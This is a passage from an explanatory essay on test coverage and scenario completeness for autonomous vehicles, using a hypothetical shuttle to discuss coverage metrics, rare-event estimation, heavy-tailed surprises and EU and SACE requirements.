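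According to Mühlenstädt and Bause, people mostly argue coverage for single factors, or for combinations of up to two or three. Tests with full coverage can therefore miss a fault that needs four conditions at once, even an ordinary combination such as rain, mud on the lens, a parked van and a child behind it. They propose instead describing traffic as a graph, in which links show which vehicles are following others or coming the other way, and checking which typical patterns appear in the data. This handles any number of vehicles, although somebody still has to choose the patterns.

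Other researchers mix several kinds of coverage into one score. *WM-Cov* (2026), a proposal for judging simulated driving tests, adds pairwise coverage because failures often come from context and behaviour together. Its formula is

coverage = α × (weighted average of single-factor coverage) + (1 − α) × (pairwise coverage)

where α is a number between 0 and 1 that somebody has to choose. The shuttle has 100% single-factor coverage and 95% pairwise coverage, so it scores 97.5% if α is 0.5 and 99.5% if α is 0.9. An assessor who receives a mixed score should ask for its parts.

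### How an easy test fills a box

A developer can count coverage from the test plan before a run or from what happens during it. Suppose a simulated map has a T-junction in the north and a lorry in the south. If the plan only has to put both on the map, the combination of lorry and T-junction counts as covered even if the shuttle never goes near the lorry. If the developer counts what happened in the run, the combination isn't covered until the shuttle meets the lorry at the junction. Alexander and colleagues suggest a demanding criterion, under which a meeting counts only if the vehicle has to act to avoid breaking a traffic rule with respect to the other road user. They consider coverage observed during the run generally more powerful, and it's hard to see why an assessor would accept the planned figure when the observed one is available.

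A person or a model still has to recognise what happened in each drive. Yildiz and colleagues, who work at Stanford and the self-driving company Nuro, start with 95 types of conflict taken from a study of ordinary human driving. People watch clips of recorded drives, each about ten seconds long, and label the conflicts they contain. An AI model trained on these labels then labels more clips, and a smaller, cheaper model learns to reproduce its answers. Yildiz and colleagues warn that the small model is only as good as the labels it learned from. If it mistakes one conflict for another, the developer may count a situation as covered when it isn't.

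Even a test in which the shuttle and lorry meet can be easy, for example if the lorry waits while the shuttle crosses with ten seconds to spare. To reveal the fault with turning lorries, both vehicles have to turn at the right moment, at suitable speeds and in particular directions, and the grid specifies none of this. Alexander and colleagues admit that testers could fill all sixty boxes without running such a case. They suggest filling each box several times with varied runs. A later section covers the statistical question of how many runs each box needs.

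Franco-Vivo's simulation shows that coverage can fall as tests get more useful. He placed one to five simulated pedestrians beside a straight road and compared pedestrians that moved at random with others that made better decisions about when to cross. He called a test interesting if a pedestrian got in the vehicle's way while a collision was still avoidable. When there were few pedestrians, the better decision-makers produced interesting tests more often but covered fewer situations. This was partly because the simulation ended each test as soon as it became interesting, which left less time for other situations to occur. But a developer who stops each run at the critical moment could get the same result.

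### The assumption behind every box

When testers put two situations in the same category, they assume that the system behaves the same way in both, or at least fails the same way. Alexander and colleagues call this the uniformity hypothesis. The shuttle's developer relies on it in using a test with one red lorry at a crossroads to represent every lorry at every crossroads on the route.

The paper argues that a coverage criterion is of little value without a theory behind it, meaning a reason to think that the uniformity hypothesis is at least close to true. This seems right, because the developer could sort situations into 60 boxes by the colour of the nearest front door and reach 100% coverage without learning anything useful about safety. The paper suggests three grounds for such a theory.

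One source of evidence is past experience of what has caused trouble for similar systems. This is good evidence where similar systems exist, but the paper itself says that autonomous robots are neither humans nor traditional software, so people are unlikely to generalise well from existing systems. For example, the conflict types that Yildiz and colleagues use come from human drivers. They show where people get into danger, which is a sensible place to look, but a camera may fail to distinguish two scenes that no human driver would mix up.

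Another basis for grouping situations is an abstract model of a robot, such as one in which every robot has to perceive, plan and act. Two situations belong in the same group if they affect the modelled functions in the same way. This can suggest missing factors, such as a lost radio link, but it can't show that a particular machine responds to the situations in the same way. For example, white and red lorries against a bright sky would count as the same obstacle in the model, but an actual vision system may detect only the red one.

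The third ground is refining a description of the environment step by step, for example from "road user" to "vehicle" to "lorry" to "articulated lorry". This makes the boxes orderly and helps people notice gaps, but it gives no rule for when to stop dividing. Anyone who stops at "lorry" has already assumed that all lorries are alike for the shuttle, so the method seems to organise the uniformity hypothesis more than support it.

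Test results help check all three. If the shuttle passes some tests in a box and fails others, the situations in that box aren't alike, and the developer should look for the difference and split the box. For instance, the shuttle's failures in a lorry box might all involve articulated lorries. Passing every test is weaker evidence that the situations are alike, because the tests may have resembled one another.

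Chance complicates this check. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) argues that coverage assumes reproducible behaviour, which is far from guaranteed for current autopilots. If the shuttle can pass a scenario once and fail the identical one later, a mixed result no longer proves that a box contains different kinds of situation. The hypothesis then has to be that the shuttle is equally likely to fail anywhere in the box, which is harder to check and makes a single test per box very weak evidence.

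### Whether higher coverage finds more faults

Even without a good theory behind it, coverage would be useful if tests with higher coverage reliably found more faults. Most of the evidence on this comes from ordinary software. Researchers typically make many copies of a program, change one small thing in each, such as a plus to a minus, and count how many of these altered copies, called mutants, make a test fail.

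*Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness* (Inozemtseva and Holmes, 2014) compares code coverage with the number of mutants caught, where a mutant is a copy of a program with a small fault deliberately added. The study used five large Java programs and 31,000 sets of tests, drawn at random from the programs' own tests. Sets with higher coverage caught more mutants, with rank correlations between 0.79 and 0.95, where 1 is perfect agreement. But those sets also contained more tests. When the researchers compared only sets of equal size, the correlations were generally moderate, and they were low when the researchers counted only mutants in code that the tests had run. For one program, the correlation fell from at least 0.80 to about zero. Stricter kinds of code coverage were hardly any better at predicting how effective a set was. Inozemtseva and Holmes conclude that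 low coverage can reveal neglected parts of a program, but high coverage doesn't show that the tests are effective.

Chen, Gopinath and colleagues (2020), in *Revisiting the Relationship Between Fault Detection, Test Adequacy Criteria, and Test Set Size*, object to comparing only test sets of equal size. People normally raise coverage by adding tests, and large sets with low coverage or small sets with high coverage are rare in practice. Using 231 real faults, they found that both the chance of detection and the number of tests rose with coverage. If they are right, holding size fixed removes part of the effect that researchers want to measure. Both sides can agree that more testing finds more faults, so an assessor who knows the coverage percentage should also ask how many tests produced it.

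The value of coverage also depends on why the tests were written and what they check. Alexander and colleagues cite a warning by Gay and colleagues that tests generated by a computer only to satisfy a coverage criterion can still be poor, and therefore see coverage as most valuable for checking tests that people designed for other reasons. *Revisiting Deep Neural Network Test Coverage from the Test Effectiveness Perspective* (2020) reports that Zhang and Mesbah found a strong correlation between the number of checks in tests and fault finding. A simulated run that checks only for collisions would add as much coverage as one that also checks speed, lane position and distance to pedestrians.

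The literature on vehicles is much smaller. In *Situation Coverage Testing for a Simulated Autonomous Car*, Hawkins and Alexander (2019) made an early attempt to measure whether situation coverage helps. They described each simulated map by three distances, such as the distance from start to target, and divided each distance into six levels, which gave 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 boxes. They planted seven faults in the car's software and compared two ways of choosing maps. Running only maps that filled a new box covered about 80% of the boxes, while running random maps for the same computing time covered 36%.

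Both methods found all seven faults. The coverage method found an average of 5.05 faults per map and the random method found 4.50, a small difference given that the coverage method achieved more than twice the coverage. In further runs with coverage between 38% and 68%, differences in coverage accounted for only about 17% of the variation in how often runs found a fault.

The result was disappointing for situation coverage, but the experiment could hardly have shown a large benefit. The researchers had chosen faults that were easy to trigger, so random testing could not do much worse. About a third of runs also included an accident when no planted fault was active, so some apparent discoveries were false. The three distances they used may also have been poor factors. A later York study, *Intersection focused Situation Coverage-based Verification and Validation Framework for Autonomous Vehicles*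 (2021), dealt with the false discoveries by running the same 100 situations with and without planted faults and counting only the extra failures.

*Causality-aware Safety Testing for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) presents a tool that looks for links between the scenario, the vehicle's movements and the rule violations that follow. The tool's coverage score for these links was 12.9 on average, against 6.8 for the best rival, and it found 98.4 different violations, against 42.4. But the tool also searches differently from its rivals, so the comparison can't show that it found more violations because of its higher coverage.

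Proma (2026), in *Targeting the Right Situations*, reports a larger difference for simulated drones in underground mines. She made five faulty versions of the drone's software and ran each ten times in random situations and ten times in situations that a set of expert rules rated as high-risk, such as dark, narrow tunnels. The random runs detected a fault in 12 of 50 cases (24%), and the high-risk runs in 48 of 50 (96%). However, Proma reports no runs with the unaltered software. A drone without the planted faults might also crash in a dark, narrow tunnel, so those faults may not have caused all 48 detections. The experiment also compares high-risk situations with random ones, rather than high coverage with low. For the high-risk runs, Proma deliberately excluded most of the situations in which the drone could fly. If the result holds up, it suggests that a developer can find more faults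 with lower coverage, at least when somebody already knows which situations are dangerous.

The largest recent study is of ordinary software. Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026), in *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate with Their Effectiveness?*, collected 101,123 tests that 11 language models had written for Java code with known real bugs. When the models worked from the corrected code, those whose tests had higher branch coverage also caught more bugs, with a correlation of 0.86 across models. The correlation was about as high when every set had ten tests. Among sets of tests from the same model, correlations were typically below 0.2. When the models worked from the buggy code, coverage was only weakly related to finding the bug, even across models. One reason is that a model may mistake the faulty behaviour for the intended behaviour and write a test that passes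 only when the bug is present.

The numbers come from Java tests, so they don't carry over to the shuttle's driving tests. But the shuttle's assessor usually has one file from one developer, which resembles the comparison within a single model more than the one across models. The system may also already contain faults, which the tests are meant to find. Zhao and colleagues found coverage least informative under these conditions.

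*In the Driver's Seat* (2026) is based on interviews with practitioners at several companies that test self-driving vehicles. They described ways to expand their collections of scenarios, but none reported an established method for deciding when coverage is sufficient.

An assessor can at least ask the developer to try the experiment on the shuttle. The developer could alter the software so that it ignores lorry length, then rerun the original scenarios with the same random settings and compare the results. The tests fill 12 of the 15 lorry boxes, but if they miss the planted fault, those 12 boxes are poor evidence that the shuttle is safe around lorries. If the tests catch the fault, that is only modest evidence in the shuttle's favour, because the developer can only plant faults that somebody has thought of.

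## Whether the list of situations is complete

If the shuttle's developer runs tests in the three empty lorry boxes, coverage rises to 100%, but the list of 60 boxes still doesn't include snow, mud on the camera or a horse. The developer could also reach 100% by deleting the three empty boxes. Completeness is the degree to which the list contains everything relevant the shuttle can meet. A coverage percentage can't measure completeness, because it only measures how much of the list was tested.

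*Towards a Completeness Argumentation for Scenario Concepts* (Glasmacher, Weber and Eckstein, 2024) argues for completeness and coverage separately. It applies completeness only to types of scenario, such as a pedestrian stepping out from behind a parked vehicle, because speeds and distances vary continuously and nobody could list every version of that event. Coverage describes how well the tests or data span the values within each listed type, such as the walking speeds found on the route. The paper defines a list as sufficiently complete if it adequately captures all relevant driving situations for a given use. It treats this as a yes-or-no matter, although "sufficiently" and "relevant" leave a lot to judgement.

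### Trying to show that something is missing

They divide the claim that the list is complete into smaller claims. They use a common description of traffic in six layers: the road network, roadside structures, temporary changes to these, moving objects, environmental conditions and digital information. They then look for evidence against each claim, such as two road users interacting in a way that fits none of the types. If they find any, they have to change the list or the reasoning behind it. This resembles the eliminative approach to safety claims, with missing items as the defeaters.

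An assessor can dismiss some doubts about the list by knowing how the system works. Radar can't detect colour, so a list for a vehicle that relies only on radar can leave colours out. If the shuttle has cameras, its developer needs a different reason for leaving them out. To settle other doubts, the assessor needs data from real traffic. Glasmacher and colleagues used inD, a set of drone recordings with 13,499 trajectories of road users at four urban junctions in Germany. They wrote rules to recognise each basic type of interaction between a vehicle and another road user. Using these rules, they found 59,253 interactions, and at least one type applied during each second of the recordings.

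The rules had to define each type by its own features. If the only types were "vehicle" and "anything else", every second would still be assigned a type, but a horse would be classified as "anything else" and nobody would notice that the list lacked horses.

This is decent evidence about movement at those four junctions, but Glasmacher and colleagues say the data fall far short of covering a reasonable ODD. They also assumed a vehicle that reacts only to how other objects move and never misperceives them. Under that assumption, the ice-cream van that looks like a missile launcher counts as an ordinary vehicle coming round a corner, so the check could not have revealed that it was missing from the list. Even a good list can become incomplete when new kinds of road user or road layout appear, so somebody has to keep comparing it with current traffic.

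### Lists from experts and lists from recordings

Developers can build a list of situations from existing knowledge, such as traffic law, crash catalogues and the system's requirements. Some use an ontology, a structured set of concepts and the relations between them. They can use it to combine "following another vehicle" and "turning left" into "following another vehicle while turning left", even if nobody has recorded an example. But they can't use it to generate situations that involve a concept missing from the ontology.

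Hazard analysis is also top-down, but it starts from possible harm. The car safety standard ISO 21448 sorts scenarios by whether engineers know them and whether they are safe. *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (Hodge, Paterson and Alexander, 2026) describes verification as concentrating on scenarios known to be unsafe, and validation on unsafe scenarios that engineers don't yet know. For the known ones, engineers look for triggering conditions, such as a particular arrangement of obstacles that exposes a weakness. Nobody can list the unknown ones, because a scenario becomes known as soon as someone writes it down. Testing every scenario in a hazard analysis therefore doesn't show how many unsafe scenarios remain unknown.

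Hodge and colleagues use language models to look for more situations. One model proposes scenarios from the system's requirements and a description of its environment, a second criticises them, and a simulator runs the revised versions. The tool then varies the scenarios that looked revealing and generates new ones. It may well suggest arrangements that a tired engineer would miss, but it starts from a written description of the environment, which Hodge and colleagues acknowledge may not capture every possible scenario. *Fundamental Considerations around Scenario-Based Testing for Automated Driving* (2020) concludes that systematic methods can control and expose the gaps in expert lists but can't guarantee completeness.

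The alternative is to build the list by recording traffic and sorting what happens. In *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database for the Scenario-Based Assessment*, de Gelder, Buermann and Op den Camp (2024) tried several ways of measuring whether such a list accounts for its recordings. They used highD, a dataset of more than 40,000 km of driving filmed by drones at six places on German motorways. They treated each of over 100,000 vehicles in turn as the one under study and extracted more than 200,000 scenarios in ten categories, such as overtaking or another vehicle cutting in.

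At least one category applied in about 75% of the recorded moments. In the rest, either there was no other vehicle or none was doing anything on the list. Adding one category, "no leading vehicle", would raise the figure to 100%.

Adding one line to a list does not make it complete, though. De Gelder and colleagues point out that two categories, driving on a motorway and driving elsewhere, would also account for every moment. A faulty detector could also raise the score by reporting scenarios that never happened. Their other measures are harder to satisfy in this way. One is the share of nearby vehicles that played a main part in some scenario. All vehicles within 10 m ahead in the same lane did, but some at 15 m did not, because the list did not cover the vehicle two places ahead in a traffic jam. The share fell substantially when they included neighbouring lanes.

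They also attached 18 descriptive tags, such as "truck" or "changing lane left", and found at least ten examples of every tag in every category. The same recordings therefore scored 100% on one measure and 75% on another. Confusingly, de Gelder and colleagues use "completeness" to mean that no details are missing from the data, and they leave measuring it to future work.

Recordings can contain events that no expert thought of, but they cover only the roads and days that were recorded. Experts can list events that were never recorded, such as a flood. It therefore makes sense to compare the two sources, as *Scenario-Representativeness Checking* (Möhlmann, Gerwinn and Garcia Padilla, 2019) proposes. Its statistical test checks whether a catalogue covers the situations in recorded traffic and whether the traffic contains those in the catalogue. The assessor can then ask about any event that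 appears in only one of them.

### How long a rare type can stay hidden

Suppose the shuttle's road trial recorded 10,000 encounters with other road users, or one every 6 km. If a type of encounter makes up a share p of the total, the chance that n independent encounters all miss it is

(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e^(−np)

To have a 95% chance of seeing the type at least once, the developer needs this to be no more than 0.05, which gives

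n ≈ ln(1/0.05) / p ≈ 3/p

To have a 95% chance of seeing a type that makes up one encounter in 10,000, the developer would need about 30,000 encounters, or 180,000 km of driving. The shuttle's trial covered a third of that distance and included 10,000 encounters. That gave the developer a 95% chance of seeing a given type only if it occurs at least once every 20,000 km or so.

Seeing all of several rare types takes longer than seeing one. If each of k types makes up a share p of encounters, the chance of missing at least one type in n encounters is at most k × e^(−np). Keeping that chance to 5% therefore takes at most about ln(k/0.05)/p encounters. For 50 types that each make up one encounter in 10,000, this is ln(1,000) × 10,000, or about 69,000 encounters. The shuttle would have to drive more than 410,000 km to have that many.

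Hauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2019), in *Did We Test All Scenarios for Automated and Autonomous Driving Systems?*, turn this reasoning into a rule for when to stop collecting data. They compare finding every scenario type to collecting a full set of football pictures through random draws. They then add a hypothetical, unseen type to the known ones and simulate draws until every type has turned up. When the hypothetical type had a one in 10,000 chance of appearing in each draw, three of their four sets of types needed about 30,000 draws for 95% confidence that every type had appeared, whether the set had 6, 15 or 45 known types. The fourth set needed 47,876 draws because it contained fifteen types almost as rare as the hypothetical one.

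In one example, a developer needs 46,561 observations for 99% confidence and has 50,000, so it can stop. If it also cares about types ten times rarer, it needs 512,982 and has to continue.

Hauer and colleagues conclude from the first figure that, with 99% probability, no unseen type of that frequency exists. Strictly, 99% is the chance that such a type would have turned up if it existed. An assessor who has good reason to expect a missing type, perhaps because a similar town has one, should be less than 99% sure that none exists.

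The calculation also assumes that each observation is an independent draw from the same traffic. Hauer and colleagues warn that collecting more data in the flatlands is unlikely to reveal what happens in the mountains. A trial of the shuttle that ran from April to September might have the same problem, because another 60,000 km the following summer would improve the figures but still include no snow. Hauer and colleagues also invented three of their four sets of types, so their experiment demonstrates the method more than it shows how much data a real developer needs.

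In *Assessing the Completeness of Traffic Scenario Categories for Automated Highway Driving Functions*, Roßberg, Neumeier and colleagues (2025) applied the method to real motorway recordings from the highD dataset. They trained a neural network on 9,841 three-second stretches of traffic and used it to sort them into categories by similarity. They then calculated how many recordings a developer would need to be 95% confident of having seen every category, including a hypothetical new one.

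| Categories | New type is 1 in 1,000 | New type is 1 in 10,000 | New type is 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 3,853 | 29,544 | 296,881 |
| 128 | 29,986 | 35,549 | 301,999 |
| 253 | 35,773 | 39,144 | 296,292 |

For a new type at a rate of one in 1,000, the same 9,841 recordings would be more than enough with 64 categories but far too few with 128. Roßberg and colleagues say this contradicts Hauer and colleagues, who found that the number of categories hardly mattered.

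The disagreement seems smaller than that. In both papers the rarest type largely determines the answer, and finer sorting creates rarer types. When the hypothetical type is much rarer than the others, as in the last column, the number of categories hardly matters in either paper. The figure of 29,986 is also close to three times 9,841, which is what the formula gives for a category that contains a single recording.

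The numbers are less useful for planning. Roßberg and colleagues call them approximations, because the intended precision would have taken trillions of simulations and they ran 100,000. They had also balanced the data so that keeping lane, moving left and moving right were about equally common, but the calculation needs the frequencies found on the motorway, which are different. Sorting scenes into finer categories made the scenes within each category more similar, which makes the uniformity hypothesis more plausible, but they found no reliable way to choose the number of categories.

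### Estimating what has not turned up

The stopping rule limits how common any one missing type can be, but the missing types may still be common together. For example, if a thousand types each made up one encounter in 100,000, they would account for 1% of all encounters, and about 600 of them would still be missing after 50,000 observations.

The types that have turned up exactly once give a clue. In this example there would be about 300 of them, and 300 divided by 50,000 is 0.6%, which is also the share of traffic that the 600 missing types make up. This is the Good-Turing estimate, which goes back to I. J. Good and Alan Turing:

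chance that the next observation is of a new type ≈ (types seen exactly once) / (all observations)

Suppose the shuttle's developer sorts its 10,000 recorded encounters by what the other road user was and did, and finds 25 types that occurred exactly once. The estimated chance that the next encounter will be of a type the trial never recorded is then 25/10,000, or 0.25%. That is about one encounter in 400, or one every 2,400 km at 6 km per encounter.

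This works because the next encounter on the road is in much the same position as one removed from the records, provided that the route and its traffic stay the same. For all but 25 of the 10,000 recorded encounters, the type would still appear among the other 9,999 if that encounter were removed. Each of those 25 would have been new to someone who had seen all the rest.

The count of 25 depends partly on luck. If it could easily have been 15 or 35, the true rate could be anywhere from one new type every 1,700 km to one every 4,000 km. Larger errors can come from the assumptions. The estimate treats encounters as independent, but unusual ones often come in groups. If a funfair visits for a week and the shuttle meets its towed carousel ten times, the carousel counts as a familiar type, even though all ten encounters came from one event. The developer would then underestimate how often new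 types turn up. Labelling mistakes can push the estimate either way, because calling a mobility scooter a bicycle hides a new type and mislabelling an ordinary cyclist may create a false one.

The choice of categories can change the answer even more. If the developer sorts the encounters only into cars, bicycles, lorries and pedestrians, each type occurs hundreds of times and none just once, so the estimate is zero. If the developer also distinguishes colour, weather and time of day, 2,000 types might occur once, and the estimate rises to 20%, or a new type every 30 km. An assessor should ask for the estimate at two or three levels of detail, and ask the developer to explain why the level used in the safety case matches the differences that affect the shuttle.

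Developers also use saturation as evidence, by plotting the number of different types found against the amount of data collected. The curve rises steeply at first and then flattens, because most later encounters repeat types already found. Glasmacher and colleagues found this pattern in the inD data, both for types of interaction and for values such as starting speed, although some quantities needed more data than others to level off.

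A curve can look flat while new types are still appearing. Its slope at the end is roughly the Good-Turing estimate of the chance that the next encounter is of a new type. For the shuttle, the last 1,000 encounters would have added only two or three types, so the curve would look almost level, yet the shuttle still meets a new type every 2,400 km. Glasmacher and colleagues therefore say that saturation can't be judged without occurrence probabilities and a required level of confidence.

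The estimate predicts how often new types of situation will appear, but not whether the shuttle will cope with them. Most may be harmless, such as a cyclist carrying a cello. The later section on the rate of harm covers how much injury to expect from unseen types.

### When surprises keep coming

Philip Koopman, an engineer who has worked on the safety of self-driving cars for about 30 years, doubts that developers can complete the list by driving. In slides for a NASA workshop, Koopman (2018) compares two imaginary vehicles that each meet an unsafe surprise once per million miles. One can meet 100 kinds of surprise and the other 100,000. Both drive a billion test miles, and their developers fix every problem they find. The table adds the number of kinds each vehicle would meet exactly once, calculated from his figures.

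| | 100 kinds of surprise | 100,000 kinds of surprise |
|---|---|---|
| Miles between surprises of a given kind | 100 million | 100 billion |
| Surprises during the test | about 1,000 | about 1,000 |
| Kinds found | practically all | about 1% |
| Kinds met exactly once | practically none | about 990 |
| Miles between surprises after the fixes | very many, with luck | 1.01 million |

The vehicle with 100,000 kinds of surprise has hardly improved after a billion miles and about a thousand repairs. Its surprises have a heavy tail, meaning that each rare kind almost never happens, but there are so many of them that their combined risk stays high. *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018), a short post by Koopman, concludes that such a tail could make it impossible to reach acceptable safety just by driving until something fails and then fixing it.

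The rate of surprises is therefore more informative than the number of known problems a developer has solved. Both vehicles have the same rate at the start of testing, so an assessor also needs to know whether the same kinds of surprise recur. If nearly every surprise is of a new kind, the Good-Turing estimate of the probability that the next one will be too is close to 100%, and fixing past surprises will help very little. If the same kinds keep returning, fixing them should lower the rate, and the developer can check whether it does.

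Even when the rate per kilometre is low, a large fleet can meet new types of situation often. One shuttle that makes 20 trips a day covers 240 km, so it would meet a new type about every ten days. Ten shuttles on similar routes would meet about one a day. Squair (2018), in *Internal Concerns at Uber Before March Fatal Crash*, credits Koopman with the same point, that very rare events become visible when a company puts many more vehicles on the road.

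*Credible Autonomy Safety Argumentation* (Koopman, Kane and Black, 2019) explains that a system which passes its tests after repeated fixes is free only of the faults those tests can find, and slightly different faults may remain. If the shuttle's developer adds each surprise to its list and repairs the software until the new test passes, the pass rate returns to nearly 100%, but surprises may remain as frequent as before.

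One can object that nobody has shown the tail to be this heavy. Koopman's figure of 100,000 kinds is an illustration, and he put a question mark after "Heavy Tail Distribution" on his slide. His example also assumes that each repair removes only one kind of surprise. If the shuttle fails to recognise a person in a yellow raincoat, better training on clothing might also help with orange raincoats, ponchos and carnival costumes. Koopman accepts that developers can generalise from what they observe to whole classes of unusual situations. A developer can measure how much a repair generalises by testing the system on related cases kept out of the training data.

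Repairs may not always work this well. In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, Koopman cites a March 2026 report about a school district that tried unsuccessfully to help train Waymo's driverless cars to stop for school buses. He suspects the difficulty lies in systems where one trained model does the whole driving task, but calls this speculation.

Another objection is that researchers can model rare events without waiting for each one to happen. *Unveiling Uniform Shifted Power Law in Stochastic Human and Autonomous Driving Behavior* (2025) reports that a single mathematical law fits both common driving patterns and rare dangerous ones. Simulations using the law gave crash rates consistent with real statistics. If this holds up, a developer could estimate how often drivers do something extreme from how often they do something mildly unusual. That would help with more extreme versions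 of behavior already on the list, such as harder braking or a later swerve, but it seems unlikely to help with situations that nobody has listed.

Many of Koopman's examples involve only ordinary objects. In one scene, a person rests a hand on a fixed stop sign, and in another, a road worker holds up a portable one. Both scenes contain a person, a pole and a sign. The vehicle should drive on after stopping for the fixed sign, but it must wait at the portable one until the worker turns it round. A list with separate entries for people, poles and signs would cover every object in both scenes without distinguishing between the scenes.

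Koopman defines an edge case as anything missing or under-represented in a system's training data, even if people find it ordinary. On that definition, no list of outside events can be complete for every vehicle, because what counts as a surprise depends on what the vehicle has learned. For the same reason, a major software update can make the old surprise rate out of date.

The shuttle's narrow ODD rules out many surprises a robotaxi could meet, but a single street can still have a foot race, Halloween costumes or a power cut that turns off every traffic light at once. Koopman and colleagues warn that unusual cases may cluster by date, weather or local event, so a month with few of them is weak evidence of how many will occur during the week of the town festival.

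Koopman says that developers need to catch only enough edge cases for people to accept the remaining risk. He doubts that robotaxis will soon manage this without human help, and points out that companies already rely on remote staff when a vehicle is uncertain. Remote help only works if the vehicle detects its own uncertainty, and machine-learning systems tend to be overconfident in unfamiliar situations.

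The same weakness affects the measured rate of surprises. If the shuttle mistakes a towed carousel for a lorry and passes it without trouble, its log may record an ordinary lorry, leaving the surprise uncounted. The assessor should therefore ask whether people reviewed a random sample of the recordings, including stretches in which the shuttle reported nothing unusual.

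## When coverage is reasonably comprehensive

Nobody can list every situation the shuttle might meet, so an assessor who insisted on complete coverage would have to reject every system. Engineers and lawmakers ask for reasonable coverage instead. People use "reasonable" here in at least three ways, which lead to different tests.

### Three meanings of "reasonably"

Two situations on the shuttle's route help to compare them. In one, a person is lying in the road at night, which is rare but deadly if the shuttle drives on. In the other, an empty plastic bag blows across the road, which happens often and seems harmless.

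"Reasonable" can mean that the tests include everything a competent person would foresee. Both situations then belong on the list, because ambulance crews know that people sometimes collapse in the road and anyone can foresee a plastic bag. The main strength of this definition is that it doesn't excuse a developer from testing an event just because it is rare. But it doesn't help the developer divide 4,000 runs between the person and the bag. What counts as foreseeable also depends on who is judging and how they describe the event. For example, anyone would foresee an ice-cream van, but hardly anyone would foresee a van that a robot's sensors mistake for a missile launcher, even though both descriptions fit the same van.

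It can also mean that the tests include everything that matters, given how often it happens and how much harm it could do. For each situation,

injuries per million km = (encounters per million km) × (chance of a wrong response) × (chance that it injures someone)

Suppose the shuttle would meet a person lying in the road once every 2 million km and always hit them. That gives 0.5 injuries per million kilometres, half of what the developer's safety claim allows. A bag is harmless as long as the shuttle doesn't brake hard for it. Suppose a bag appears every 50 km, or 20,000 times per million kilometres, and the shuttle mistakes one in 1,000 for a solid object and brakes hard. If one hard stop in 100 throws a standing passenger to the floor, the bags cause 0.2 injuries per million kilometres, though these injuries would usually be milder.

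The exposure estimate is the weak point, because nobody has measured how often people lie in this road. Alexander and colleagues warn that some situations thought to be very rare will be more common than the developer estimates. They suggest that a developer with a target of 1 in a million might need to estimate a situation's probability at 1 in 100 million before dismissing it as too improbable. That margin covers each omitted situation separately, but a hundred of them, each with a probability of 1 in 100 million, have a combined probability of about 1 in a million.

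Finally, "reasonable" can mean that the developer searches until further searching costs more than it finds. The benefit of another round of tests is roughly

(chance that it reveals a fault) × (harm that repairing the fault would prevent)

Testing with a simulated person in the road costs little, and a fault there could kill someone, so the test is clearly worthwhile. A few hundred runs with plastic bags may also be worthwhile, but the next ten thousand probably aren't. Stopping when further tests no longer justify their cost works worst for rare, deadly situations that nobody has named. A random search might run for years before it produced one, so the developer would probably stop first. A developer with a poor search method also finds little, and can use that as an excuse to stop early. The developer pays for the tests but the town suffers the injuries, so the assessor has to count both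 the cost and the injuries. A fault would do about ten times as much harm in a fleet of ten shuttles as in one, which justifies a longer search.

An assessor can use each of the three meanings for a different decision. Foresight is a good guide to which situations to list, and risk is a good guide to how thoroughly to test each one. Cost is a fair reason to end an open-ended search for new situations, but a poor reason to skip a cheap test that somebody has already proposed.

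### What the rules require

The European Commission's 2022 regulation on fully automated vehicles mainly uses reasonable foreseeability as its standard. It defines nominal scenarios, meaning ordinary traffic, as "reasonably foreseeable situations" within the ODD, and requires the system to drive in "all reasonably foreseeable critical traffic scenarios in the ODD". It defines critical scenarios to include "unexpected conditions with an exceptionally low probability of occurrence".

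Requiring foresight of the unexpected makes most sense if people can foresee a kind of event without expecting it on a particular day, as with the person in the road. On this reading, a low probability alone doesn't excuse leaving a situation out. The definitions don't specify whose foresight counts.

Under the 2022 regulation, the manufacturer must describe how it selected its scenarios. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) amends that regulation, leaving the definitions of nominal and critical scenarios unchanged but adding detailed rules for cars that park themselves. The manufacturer "shall select relevant scenarios" from a list according to the ODD. The approval authority can demand additional scenarios within the ODD and sets the pass and fail criteria. This division seems sensible because the manufacturer knows the system best but has an interest in easy tests.

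The parking rules also show how a definition of relevance can go wrong. In one test, the car has to stop for the "smallest relevant object" in up to eight places, such as behind a curve or on a ramp. The amendment defines this object as the smallest vulnerable road user that the feature can detect, and the manufacturer specifies the object's size. Taken literally, this definition means that a car that can't detect toddlers would never have to stop for one in this test. A separate duty to avoid all collisions with road users in the car's path makes that interpretation hard to defend, but an assessor should still ask how the manufacturer chose the size.

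UN Regulation No. 185 covers passenger vehicles of every size class, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026), so it would apply to a shuttle bus. The drafts that Inside Global Tech described also referred to reasonably foreseeable conditions. Until the planned guidance appears, two authorities could disagree about which conditions qualify.

The University of York describes UL 4600, the safety-case standard, as requiring a mix of formal analysis, tests of the system's behaviour, tests of its internal structure, closed-course tests and public-road tests. A mix helps because each method misses different things, but a developer could use all five and still test too few situations.

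*Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026), written partly for reviewers, gives assessors the most direct help. It requires the developer to justify in the test plan why the coverage is sufficient. The justification should consider whether there are tests for each safety requirement, and enough tests for the features of the operating domain and their combinations. It should also consider the operating scenarios and improbable but potentially serious edge cases. SACE gives no numerical threshold for sufficient coverage, so the assessor still has to judge the developer's reasons.

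### Four claims behind reasonable coverage

A developer who calls its coverage reasonable is making four claims, often without stating them:

- The list omits little that matters.
- The situations within each item are alike enough for the tests to represent them.
- The developer tested each item enough.
- The risk from whatever the tests left out is tolerable.

The argument fails if any one of these is false.

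A list can seem complete because the people who wrote it chose what to count. *Risk Assessments for Evasive Emergency Maneuvers in Autonomous Vehicles* (Arab, Khaleghi and Aslansefat, 2026) describes 1,880 simulations of emergency manoeuvres at a T-junction, which varied the vehicle's speed, the time to collision and the grip of the road. It reports 100% coverage of both the hazards and the range of these three quantities, but acknowledges that people can't identify every hazardous state beforehand. The 100% refers only to the hazards the researchers had identified and the quantities they had chosen.

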